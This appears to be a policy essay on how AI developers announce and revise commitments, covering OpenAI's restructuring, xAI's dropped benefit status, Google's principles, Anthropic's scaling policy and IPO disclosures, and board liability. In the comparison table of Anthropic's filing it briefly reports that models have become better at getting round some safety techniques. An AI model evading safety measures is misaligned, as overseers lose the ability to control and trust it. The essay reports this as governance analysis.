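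The December announcement was partly a proposal and partly a decision. OpenAI (2024) wrote that its board was "evaluating" the structure, but also that a new public benefit corporation "will run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares and hire its own staff for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. OpenAI did not state that the nonprofit would lose control of the company, so readers had to infer this from the limited role the nonprofit would keep.

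Not For Private Gain later stated incorrectly that OpenAI had not committed to making its mission the new corporation's public benefit. The December post had named the mission as the public benefit. But the directors would only have had to balance the mission against other interests, so the critics' main concern was still justified.

OpenAI said that investors needed "conventional equity" before they would provide the sums it now required, but did not mention that it had already accepted money on that condition. According to The Fletcher School, the $6.6 billion raised in late 2024 would turn into debt unless OpenAI converted to a more traditional business. A reader who knew this might have wondered how free the board was to choose the best structure for the mission.

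The plan quickly drew objections. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, saw "red flags" in it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). He wanted to know who would hold the voting rights and feared that a well-funded charity on the side would make it easier for the business to become a "normal company". Fortune (2025) reported that former employees, charities and other advocates asked both attorneys general to block the plan.

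On May 5, 2025, the board reversed the central part of the December plan when OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Taylor wrote that the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. In a letter to staff published with the announcement, Altman wrote that OpenAI was a nonprofit that oversees and controls the for-profit, and that this "will not change." The announcement called the new version an "updated plan", and neither Taylor nor Altman mentioned that the December plan would have changed the nonprofit's control.

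Ten days later, on May 15, OpenAI's lawyers wrote to California's attorney general about a petition from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations. In *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), they wrote that it was "just not true" that the company proposed to eliminate the nonprofit's control over its core work. This was accurate by then, but the petition dated from April 9, when the December plan was the only one OpenAI had published, and the petitioners had read that plan much as Delaware did. The lawyers disclosed that the board had made its decision "this month", so the letter was not misleading on that point. It was still unfair to the petitioners, because their "misconceptions" came from OpenAI's own announcement.

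The attorney general also received details that were missing from the public post.

| Subject | December 2024, in public | May 2025, in public | May 2025, to California | October 2025, final documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the company | The new corporation will "run and control" the business | The nonprofit will keep control | The nonprofit alone will appoint directors, can remove them at any time, and must consent to a sale or a new mission | As described to California, but a two-thirds vote of stockholders can also remove directors |
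| The mission | The corporation's public benefit | Unchanged | Unchanged, though the letter words it in two ways | Identical for the Foundation and the Group |
| Mission against profit | Directors balance them | The corporation must consider both | Directors balance the mission, stockholders and the people affected | Mission only on safety and security, a balance on everything else |
| Reason for the change | Investors need ordinary shares | AI may need trillions of dollars | The same, plus investments that depend on "near-term structure changes" | Not covered |

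OpenAI's public and private accounts in May did not conflict, but the private one, given only to the attorney general, was more useful because it listed the powers OpenAI meant by "control." That word can mean anything from running a company day to day to choosing its directors once a year. The board could have published the list on May 5.

The letter also contained an error that a promise register would have caught. The lawyers first gave the mission correctly, as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, but later described it as "to develop AGI that benefits all of humanity". OpenAI's tax returns for 2021 to 2023 contain much the same mistake. The slip is more serious here than in a blog post because the letter was meant to "ensure an accurate record" for a regulator.

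OpenAI gave formal notice of the transaction on October 10 and 13, 2025, signed the memorandum with California on October 27 and closed the deal the next day. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) announced that the nonprofit "remains in control" and that OpenAI had made "several changes" after talking to the attorneys general. He did not list the changes or link to the conditions, so readers had to get them from the two states.

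The nonprofit did remain "in control", but its control had shrunk considerably. Not For Private Gain points out that the old operating agreement required the business to put the mission and the OpenAI Charter above everything else. The Group's directors now have to do this only on safety and security. OpenAI also dropped the caps on investors' profits and its promise that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". In return, the nonprofit received 26% of the stock, then worth about $130 billion, and the right to more shares if the stock's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The public would have learned more from a table of the nonprofit's old and new powers than from the word "remains".

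Taylor wrote that the talks with the attorneys general had lasted nearly a year. Delaware's review had lasted over a year by then, and California Attorney General Rob Bonta described an investigation of a year and a half in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). These rough figures suggest that both states were looking into the plan before OpenAI discussed it with them in any depth.

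OpenAI's early announcement still had some value because the December post gave former staff and charities a definite plan to oppose, and the final structure protects the mission better than that plan would have. If OpenAI had negotiated in private and published only the result, the public would have had no chance to influence it. The company could have had this benefit and avoided the later embarrassment by saying in December that the nonprofit would give up control, that two attorneys general would probably review the change, and that the board would wait for their views before deciding.

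### What the restructuring agreements require OpenAI to communicate

Several conditions in the memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) cover what the company must tell the public, the state and its parent.

The Group has to publish the OpenAI Charter, which the memorandum refers to "as published" at a particular web address. This could mean the text as it stood in October 2025 or whatever OpenAI later puts there. The first reading is more sensible, because a duty to publish a text that the company can rewrite at any time would barely constrain it. The board should assume that the attorneys general expect advance notice of any rewording.

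The Group must publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates "its progress toward its mission". This goes well beyond Delaware's requirement of a report to stockholders every two years. But the condition doesn't specify what the report must contain or measure, and a report meant to demonstrate progress can easily leave out failures. The board could address both problems by choosing the measures before the year begins.

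Members of the OpenAI Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must also meet with the California attorney general's office twice a year, and senior executives of the Group must do so every quarter, or more often if needed. The two sides agree on an agenda beforehand, and OpenAI must provide timely information about its operations. With up to six scheduled meetings a year, OpenAI should be able to tell the office about another restructuring before it is in the news.

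The Group needs the Foundation's written approval to adopt a new mission or new governance guidelines, to sell the company or its material assets, or to issue new stock that carries a vote on directors, apart from certain issues of ordinary shares. The notice to the attorneys general matters more than this approval, because the two boards overlap so much and the notice involves someone from outside.

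The Foundation has to give that notice at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the Group, a material reduction in the rights of its Class N stock, or a move of either headquarters out of California. A notice that arrives after 5 p.m., or on a weekend or holiday, counts as filed on the next business day. The notice must include all the material facts, or it does not count as filed.

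| When the notice arrives | When it counts as filed | Earliest date for consent |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, December 4, 2026, 4 p.m. | Friday, December 4 | Friday, December 25 |
| Friday, December 4, 2026, 6 p.m. | Monday, December 7 | Monday, December 28 |
| The same, but a missing fact arrives at noon on Wednesday, December 16 | Wednesday, December 16 | Wednesday, January 6, 2027 |

Being two hours late on a Friday therefore adds three days, while leaving out one material fact can add weeks. A cautious lawyer would allow an extra day in each case, because the state might argue that the full 21 days had to pass before the consent. Nobody should set a press conference date until the attorney general's office has confirmed that the notice is complete.

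The rule gives the attorney general time to respond but no veto, although the state can hire experts at the Foundation's expense and go to court if it objects. It applies to the Foundation's consent and not to announcements, so OpenAI could still present a plan to the public before notifying anyone, as it did in 2024. The rule also doesn't cover material changes to the Safety and Security Committee's authority. The Foundation must tell California before making them, but the memorandum doesn't specify how many days before. The memorandum doesn't require any notice before OpenAI weakens a safety framework.

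OpenAI has another reason to be accurate with the state. California agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had not left out any material facts, and relied "expressly and solely" on what the company had told it. If one of those statements turned out to be false, the attorney general could argue that the agreement no longer held. The board should therefore have someone check letters to regulators in the same way as public statements.

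### xAI and Google: changes that others had to discover

xAI was a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a PBC, so it had to get an outside assessment of its effect on society every year and publish a report, according to The Decoder. It gave up that status in May 2024 in a filing with Nevada's secretary of state, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. It did not announce the change. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit that also takes part in Not For Private Gain, found the filing, and CNBC reported it in August 2025.

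xAI kept the credibility of being a public benefit corporation (PBC) for a year after it had stopped having a PBC's duties, because people still described it as one. One of Musk's own lawyers did so in a court filing against OpenAI in May 2025, according to a Dailymotion summary of CNBC's report. OpenAI made the same mistake that month, in Altman's letter to staff and in its lawyers' letter to California, and so did Fortune. Altman cited xAI as evidence that the PBC had become the standard form for companies like his.

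xAI apparently never published an impact report while it had the status. Why it gave up the status, and what its directors discussed, is not public. The filing itself was open to anyone who looked, so xAI did not hide the change in a legal sense. But few people check a state's corporate records for a company they believe they already understand, which is why a board should announce the loss of a status as prominently as the company once announced the status itself.

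On February 4, 2025, Google published new AI principles without pointing out that they dropped its list of applications it would not pursue. The list had been in the principles since Google adopted them in June 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The list included weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance that violated international norms. The new principles promise human oversight, due diligence and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

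James Manyika, a senior vice-president, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, explained the new principles in a blog post the same day. They argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security. This is a serious argument for dropping the pledge, but they never mentioned the pledge, and journalists told the public it was gone. They also didn't mention any decision by Alphabet's board. No governance document required a board decision, because the principles were a voluntary policy.

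Google should have added a sentence to the blog post saying that the pledge no longer applied. It had said in 2018 that it would adapt its approach as it learned, and its old text was still easy to find, but some employees had stayed because of the pledge and deserved to be told directly.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic handled its change far more openly, though it gave up a more demanding promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework, dates from September 2023. In earlier versions, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. As models passed certain thresholds, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to adopt a stricter set of safeguards. It defined the first sets in detail and left the later ones mostly open.

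Anthropic published Version 3.0 on February 24, 2026, and it took effect the same day. It separates what the company will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard alone. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, the thresholds had proved hard to apply, because models passed the quick tests for biological knowledge, while longer studies gave unclear results and finished after newer models had appeared. Second, governments, especially in Washington, had moved towards competitiveness and away from safety. Third, one company might be unable to implement the safeguards for the most capable models. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

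Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if the company paused while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company still promises to delay development if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a good case that it has contained the risk. Both promises depend on evidence about other companies that Anthropic admits it will often lack.

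In exchange, the policy now requires Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, along with a roadmap of safety goals that it will grade in public. Both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report when Anthropic decides to go ahead partly because other companies' models are already dangerous. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the reports let Anthropic signal that it considers the industry's risk unacceptably high even while it proceeds. That signal is useful to governments, but in sending it Anthropic also admits that the policy allows it to proceed.

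Critics focused on the loss of the fixed trigger. Semafor summarised the change as Anthropic dropping its pledge to pause. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had read an early draft and told TIME that the change was understandable. But he worried that without clear thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Another objection is that Anthropic made the promise despite foreseeing the difficulty, and got credit for it, including from people who chose to work there. Anthropic says it recognised from the start that one company could probably not meet the later requirements alone, and that it hoped governments would have stepped in by then.

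Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying it out, propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. Anthropic did not publish how the directors voted or what the trustees advised. The trustees' views would have been especially interesting because they have no financial stake in the company and the change removed a possible obstacle to its growth.

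The announcement explained the reasons for the change well but was less clear about what had changed in the policy's text. Anthropic kept every earlier version online, but its blog post described "more realistic unilateral commitments" and never mentioned pausing, so readers had to open the policy to find what the company had given up. The policy also requires Anthropic to log the differences from the previous version. Anthropic did so at length for version 2.0, but for 3.0 it called the update a "comprehensive rewrite" and linked to the blog post. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) offers marked-up comparisons for the four smaller updates since then but none for 3.0. A table showing whether each old commitment was kept, changed or dropped would be easier to read than a marked-up comparison of a complete rewrite.

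Publishing the text helped improve it, because readers found unclear passages that Anthropic (2026) corrected in April. Anthropic also added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. Later that month, it gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers.

Anthropic used that freedom in November. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. This counts against the view that Anthropic gave up its pledge so that it would never have to slow down. But the pause covers general release, whereas the old commitment also covered training, and because the pause is voluntary, Anthropic can end it at any time.

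### Telling a revision from a retreat

Some safety commitments have to change because companies write them before they understand the technology. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months because the short deadline had forced staff to rush the tests. The original rule was probably a bad one, and a company that kept it would have learned less about its models. If people treated every change as a betrayal, companies would also promise less, or word their promises too loosely to ever need changing.

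The opposing argument is that a promise matters only when it is hard to keep. If a company revises it at that point, the promise only described what the company already wanted to do. The testing deadline fits this account, since Anthropic relaxed it after missing it. On May 14, 2025, the company also narrowed its stricter security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, in the same month that it had to bring the standard into force. It explained that few employees could steal a model and that the main dangers did not depend on theft. That may be right, but the timing makes it hard for an outsider to tell.

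The 2026 revision has the same problem. On February 10 Anthropic wrote that its latest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that it had. Two weeks later the company replaced the system of thresholds. It presented this as acting before it reached the higher levels, which is better than acting afterwards, but it was already close enough to them to be under pressure.

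Anthropic's promise seems to have constrained the company while compliance was affordable, so "never a constraint" goes too far in its case. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build better filters against weapons-related requests and to treat safeguards as a condition of launching models, and that it could do all this at reasonable cost. It withdrew the promise before anyone could find out whether it would hold if compliance cost more.

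Only the first of Anthropic's three reasons, the unclear test results, is new knowledge about the technology. Those results justify replacing a threshold that nobody could apply. They do not by themselves justify a lower standard, since a company that cannot tell whether a model is dangerous could assume that it is, as Anthropic says it did in earlier cases. The other two reasons, which concern what governments and competitors were doing, may be good ones, but the promise was supposed to hold under that kind of pressure.

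A board cannot read its executives' motives any better than the public can, but it can adopt a procedure that allows genuine revisions and discourages changes made to escape a promise. When the company makes a promise, it should state what evidence would justify changing it. A change that makes the promise stricter can take effect at once, but one that loosens it should wait, perhaps for 60 days, and should not apply to any model that is already in training or close to the threshold. Executives who have learned something new can wait that long with little harm, and nobody can use the change to release a particular model next week.

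The company should also publish what the old promise would have required over the next year and how much complying would have cost. This is the most uncomfortable part of the announcement and probably the most informative. If complying would have cost nothing, readers will have little reason to suspect the motive for the change. If it would have delayed a profitable model, they can judge whether the evidence is strong enough to justify the change. Finally, people who do not profit from the change should have to approve it.

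The procedure for changing commitments needs an exception for emergencies. For instance, a company that has promised to publish details of every safeguard might discover that those details help attackers, and would then have to suspend the promise the same day. The board could allow the suspension for a fixed period, after which the promise would take effect again unless the directors had completed the full procedure.

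Anthropic already does some of this. It says it will try not to lower a goal in its safety roadmap simply because it cannot reach it, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording and target date of goals it has completed or substantially changed. It also has trustees with no financial interest, but it consults them only when the policy itself changes. The board could give the trustees a vote on any change that loosens a commitment, as it has already done for the choice of outside reviewers.

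## Speaking to investors around a stock-market listing

Federal securities law limits what a company may say before its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. It also makes the company's directors personally liable for errors in the registration statement. Anthropic (2026) announced that its IPO closed on November 20, 2026. The company and some existing stockholders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion, of which Anthropic received $91.6 billion.

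### The rules at each stage

The Securities Act of 1933 restricts offers, and the SEC reads that word broadly. Publicity that stirs up interest in a company can count as an offer even if it never mentions shares.

| Stage | Anthropic's dates in 2026 | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| Before the public filing | Until October 26 | No offers to the general public |
| After filing, before the SEC lets the registration statement take effect | October 26 to November 18 | Spoken offers are legal. Written offers must follow special rules. No sales |
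| Sale | November 18 to 20 | The company sells shares with a final prospectus, the part of the registration statement written for investors |
| Listed company | From November 19 | Regular reports, and equal access to important news |

Lawyers use the term "gun-jumping" for promotion during the first stage. The SEC can delay the offering, and people who bought shares after an illegal offer have a year to demand their money back. A company may still publish the kind of factual news it regularly gives its customers and privately gauge large institutional investors' interest. Submitting a confidential draft to the SEC does not end this stage, because the SEC does not count the draft as a filing.

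Rule 135 lets a company announce a planned offering in a short notice. The notice can give the company's name, the type and amount of stock, the rough timing and a brief statement of purpose, but it can't name the banks. Anthropic used the rule for a notice that Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* dates to June 1. In a few sentences, Anthropic wrote that it had submitted a draft but had not set a price or number of shares, and that the offering would depend on market conditions.

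A company can present itself to investors in a roadshow once its registration statement has been public for 15 days. After the public filing, it can also use a free writing prospectus, any written offer outside the formal prospectus, including a web page or a mass email. The company must usually file this material with the SEC, and the material must not conflict with the registration statement. Anthropic's offering website has a founders' letter and a roadshow video with chapters on customers such as the insurer AIG. The site's financial highlights begin with quarterly revenue of $17.0 billion, more than 12 times the figure a year earlier. The registration statement also gives that quarter's operating loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

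The SEC declared the registration statement effective on November 18, and Anthropic set its price the same day (Anthropic, 2026). The declaration does not mean that the SEC has judged the prospectus accurate or adequate. Anthropic tells buyers this on the cover and adds that claiming otherwise is a crime.

A listed company files annual and quarterly reports, and it must report certain major events within four business days. Under Regulation FD, if it gives important information to analysts or large investors, it must give the same information to everyone. The SEC applied this rule to social media in 2013, after the chief executive of Netflix announced a viewing record on his own Facebook page. The SEC concluded that a company may use such channels if it has told investors which ones to watch. Anthropic's board should therefore decide whether Dario Amodei's personal website is one of those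 channels.

### What executives can say during an offering

An interview complicated Google's stock-market listing in 2004. Its founders had talked to Playboy before the company filed, and the magazine published the interview while the offering was under way. Google added the full text to its prospectus, with corrections. Under rules the SEC adopted in 2005, a company can usually comply by filing such an interview within four business days of learning about it.

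Amodei's essays were a harder case, because he wrote them himself. He published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026, after the confidential draft but before the public filing, when Anthropic could not make a public offer. Amodei (2026) argued that companies should slow down, which does little to promote Anthropic's shares. But he also wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, which could raise interest in an AI company's shares.

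A company can reduce the risk by publishing such essays more than 30 days before it files, not mentioning the offering in them, and taking reasonable steps to stop their further distribution during those 30 days. For Anthropic, that meant publishing before September 26. An essay about public policy is probably not an offer in any case, but the general counsel should still read it first because an SEC objection could delay the sale.

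The second essay, which called for legislation, raised fewer problems. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, dates it to November 30, ten days after the offering closed. Anthropic had sold its shares by then, so it had little reason to file the essay as a free writing prospectus. Securities dealers still had to make the prospectus available to buyers until mid-December, and many lawyers advise executives to stay quiet until that period ends. Amodei published before then, but his essay was about risk assessments and outside testing and bore little resemblance to an invitation to buy stock.

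The content of *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) could matter under the rules for listed companies. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had already taken voluntary steps towards the limits he wanted in law, and Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models that month. If the directors already expected a costly slowdown on November 18, the company had to disclose it in the registration statement. If they decided on it later, they needed to consider how to tell all investors at once. The minutes should show the date they first discussed the slowdown.

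### Directors' liability for the registration statement

Section 11 of the Securities Act lets people who bought shares under a registration statement sue if it misstated an important fact or left out one it needed to include. They can sue the company, everyone who signed the statement, the underwriting banks and every director in office when it took effect, including directors who did not sign. They do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them.

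The company has almost no defence if the statement was false. A director can escape liability through the due diligence defence, by proving that they investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe the statement was true. In a Delaware suit over failed oversight, the stockholder instead has to prove that the director acted in bad faith. A clause in the certificate of incorporation that protects directors from damages for carelessness does not apply here.

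The leading case on the due diligence defence is Escott v. BarChris (1968), which concerned a bowling-alley builder that went bankrupt. The court held one outside director liable even though he had joined the board only a month before the registration statement took effect. He had asked about the company's reputation and accepted what its managers told him. The court also rejected the defence of a director who was the company's lawyer, because he had not checked the managers' answers against contracts and minutes that he could easily have read.

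Directors can rely more heavily on the parts of a registration statement that an expert has certified, such as audited accounts, but safety claims are rarely certified. Directors who sign a statement about how an AI company contains its models therefore need to examine the evidence themselves or have someone they trust examine it. A dated file for each claim, showing the evidence and who checked it, would be a large part of their defence.

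Under the Supreme Court's decision in Omnicare (2015), a sincere opinion is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong, but it can mislead if the company leaves out facts about its basis. For example, a company might write "we believe our safeguards are adequate" after its own security team has concluded the opposite. Readers would assume that the company had consulted that team, so a court could find the sentence misleading even if the chief executive believed it.

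Section 11 damages start from the fall in the share price below the offering price. If Anthropic's shares dropped from $83 to $60 before a suit, and every buyer still held them, the claim would be $23 on each of 1.127 billion shares, or about $26 billion. If the defendants proved that something else caused part of the fall, that part would be subtracted. Outside directors normally pay only for their own share of the blame unless they knew about the falsehood, and insurance usually covers much of what they owe. But in 2005 former directors of WorldCom, a telephone company that had faked its profits, paid nearly $25 million of their own money to settle.

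Section 11 does not protect everyone who bought shares that week. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other companies paid Anthropic about $26.0 billion for non-voting stock in a private sale outside the registration statement. If they felt misled, they would have to rely on other law, mainly Rule 10b-5.

Rule 10b-5 forbids false or misleading statements in connection with buying or selling securities. It covers blog posts, interviews and product announcements if investors would reasonably rely on them, and it applies to private companies that sell shares as well as listed ones. Plaintiffs find it harder to use than section 11 because they must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was. Half-truths break the rule, but the Supreme Court confirmed in Macquarie v. Moab (2024) that silence alone does not.

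The US Supreme Court held in 2011 that only the person with ultimate authority over a statement "makes" it under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main anti-fraud rule. Directors who never saw a chief executive's post will therefore usually not be liable for it in a private suit.

### Why forecasts have less protection in a first offering

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects a company in private suits over a forecast if the company labels the statement as a forecast and adds meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. Even without such warnings, the plaintiff has to prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false.

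The safe harbor for forecasts covers only companies that already report to the SEC, and it expressly excludes initial public offerings. The usual explanation is that investors have no public record of the company's earlier forecasts to judge it by, while insiders know far more than the investors whose money they are about to receive. Courts may still find a forecast harmless if the warnings beside it are specific enough. A company going public therefore has a strong reason to write a long "risk factors" section in its prospectus, listing what could go wrong.

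Anthropic's promises about medicine may show the effect. In September, Amodei gave a timeline of 5 to 10 years for curing most major diseases. On the offering website, Anthropic wrote only that AI, "if managed well", could bring such cures "within reach", which would be very hard to prove false.

After a listing, the safe harbor applies to ordinary forecasts but not to statements of present fact. For example, it may protect the statement "We expect to finish the new monitoring system by June", but it does not protect "The new system covers all our tests".

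### Companies accused of overstating their AI

Investors and regulators have already used these laws against claims about AI, mostly claims that overstated what a product could do. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, a listed company that sold voice software to drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that the software removed the need for staff to take orders, but the SEC found that most orders had needed human help.

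That April the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. He had raised more than $42 million from investors after telling them that AI completed customers' purchases. Prosecutors alleged that workers in the Philippines made the purchases by hand and that the rate of automation was effectively zero. Nate was not publicly listed. In June stockholders sued Apple, alleging that it had exaggerated how soon a more capable version of Siri would be ready.

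A developer of frontier models can also overstate its AI less obviously, by warning that a model is dangerously capable, since the warning also advertises the model's power. A week after the first public filing, Anthropic added a passage about its Responsible Scaling Policy to its risk factors. According to Rijo, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". In February, the company had said only that it was getting harder to rule out that its models could automate AI research.

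The new passage may alarm a safety researcher and encourage an investor to buy, so directors should check that the evidence supports the claim and that the company has told its safety staff and the public the same thing. They must keep checking until the registration statement takes effect, because liability under section 11 depends on its accuracy as of that day. Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on November 17, one day before it set the offering price.

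### Anthropic's registration statement as a public statement

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports about 94 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's filing of roughly 300 pages. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts them at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's IPO. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that some of its own people share this concern. It also said that the entire insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

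Some of the warnings in Anthropic's IPO filing concern its public statements. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its policy positions and its executives' remarks "have attracted, and may continue to attract, criticism" from powerful politicians. The company might face investigations, selective enforcement, or worse treatment in government contracts and visa decisions. Its conflict with the Pentagon is an example of this risk. In February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's "supply-chain risk" label in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

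Anthropic was right to write "have attracted" and not only "may attract". In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet for presenting a risk as hypothetical after it had already happened. Alphabet had found a flaw that exposed users' data on its Google+ social network, but in its next reports to investors it disclosed no important change in its risks. It later settled for $350 million.

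Anthropic also told investors that it expects to keep speaking out. Its directors signed a document that lists Amodei's essays as a business risk, so they can no longer treat the essays as a private matter. They may decide that the mission justifies the political consequences and let him continue, but they should make that decision knowingly and record it.

The filing can be compared with other statements on the same subjects.

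| Subject | In the registration statement | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Danger to humanity | Advanced AI could pose existential risks | Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. In November he wrote that "the right choices" can make AI's risks "very small" |
| Slowing down | On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will not slow down alone, and will lose to rivals unless its AI can improve itself | In September Amodei wrote "We must slow the pace". In November he proposed legal speed limits to prevent full self-improvement |
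| Control of its models | Models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, and Anthropic's ability to measure their alignment "may decline" | Amodei's website describes the company as dedicated to AI that is "steerable, interpretable and safe" |

The first two statements can both be true. Amodei's 10% to 25% covers everything developers and governments might do, while "very small" applies only if they choose well. Lifland doubts the risk would be very small even then, and argues that getting it very low would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. Investors still learn much more from Amodei's number than from the word "could", which fits a chance of one in four as well as one in a million.

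The statements about slowing down are the hardest to reconcile. Amodei's September plan had three steps, and Anthropic committed itself alone only to the first, letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The other two needed governments and competitors. Mowshowitz found the same division in the filing, so the filing matches the details of the plan but not the impression that "We must slow the pace" leaves on a casual reader. A company can consistently ask for limits on the whole industry while keeping pace with its competitors, but it should say so in the essay as plainly as in the prospectus.

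The website describes control as an aim, while the filing describes it as a present difficulty. A sales page would conflict with the filing if it claimed, without qualification, that Anthropic's models were already steerable and safe. The staff who prepare risk factors should send each one to whoever approves sales pages, because a warning to investors can undermine a reassurance to customers.

### Does the filing play down the danger?

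Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and impersonally, treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones, and plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The company had a commercial reason to do this. Axios noted in June that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation could lead some investors to value the stock less. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) objects that the law requires a warning to people who buy the shares, although everyone else bears the danger too, without being asked. The warnings also don't commit Anthropic to anything, since it could describe a risk of extinction accurately and in detail and then do nothing about it.

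A registration statement is meant to inform buyers, while promises belong in the certificate and the safety framework. The statement is valuable because of the liability behind it. Amodei can easily revise an essay next month, but a false account of Anthropic's safety practices in the filing could cost the company billions and make its directors personally liable. That risk may also lead the company to disclose things it would leave out of a blog post, such as the warning that it is getting worse at measuring its models' alignment. The filing also tells buyers that the company's product might endanger humanity, which few companies have ever done.

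This answers the complaint about commitments better than the complaint about emphasis. The length of the risk factors proves little, since a reader can easily miss a few sentences in 69,800 words, and long warnings protect the company in court. Anthropic could have used a single page near the front to say how likely it thinks a catastrophe is and what it would give up to reduce that risk.

*Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) makes a different criticism by comparing the filing with the company's lobbying. Anthropic opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 and later endorsed the much weaker SB 53. The full record is more favorable to the company, because after SB 1047 was amended, Amodei told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. But an investor who reads that Anthropic's support for regulation carries political risk would also want to know which regulation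 it has resisted.

### OpenAI and SpaceX

OpenAI still plans its own listing. In June, Axios expected OpenAI to have made its registration statement public by the time Anthropic priced its shares. Until OpenAI files publicly, Sam Altman's interviews are subject to the same limits on offers that applied to Amodei in September. OpenAI will also have to describe its safety practices to investors, so it should first determine whether it kept its promises in the Preparedness Framework.

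OpenAI's two boards create an unusual gap in liability. OpenAI Group's directors would be liable under section 11, but Kolter and Christiano are only observers on that board. In a 2019 case about Tibet Pharmaceuticals, a federal appeals court held that nonvoting observers were not liable as directors. The two people on the Foundation's board with the most expertise in AI safety might therefore not be liable to investors under section 11. The Group's directors would struggle to show that they had investigated reasonably if they signed off on the safety passages without asking Kolter's committee to check them.

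SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its directors are liable for the registration statement's claims about xAI's models and their safety. Promises on xAI's website are not part of that document unless SpaceX included them. A false promise there could still violate Rule 10b-5, but an investor suing under that rule would have to prove knowledge or recklessness.

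## Correcting false statements and handling disputes between board and chief executive

Even a company that checks its claims will sometimes publish something false. Staff misread a log, the facts change, or an executive guesses in an interview. The board then has to make sure the company corrects the error and finds out how it happened. This is hardest when the chief executive may be at fault, because directors depend on that person for most of what they know about the company.

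### From discovery to correction

Before the company does anything else, its general counsel should save a copy of the false statement and tell staff to keep anything relevant, including disappearing messages on personal phones. This order can cover the whole company or only the people involved. A narrow order is cheaper but may miss people, because nobody knows yet who was involved. If a company deliberately destroys messages it should have kept for a lawsuit, a federal judge can tell the jury to assume they were unfavourable to the company.

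Someone then has to find out who wrote and approved the statement, who knew it was false, and when they found out. Internal staff can usually answer these questions within days, which is enough for a wrong number on a product page. If an executive or director may be at fault, the board needs outside investigators who report to directors who were not involved. A law firm can usually keep its interviews confidential. A technical evaluator has less legal protection but can judge whether a model behaved as the company claims.

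The people who relied on the statement should hear the correction next, starting with anyone who could still be harmed. Customers may need a few hours' notice to protect themselves before attackers read the news. Under Regulation FD, a listed company can't give large investors the same advance notice.

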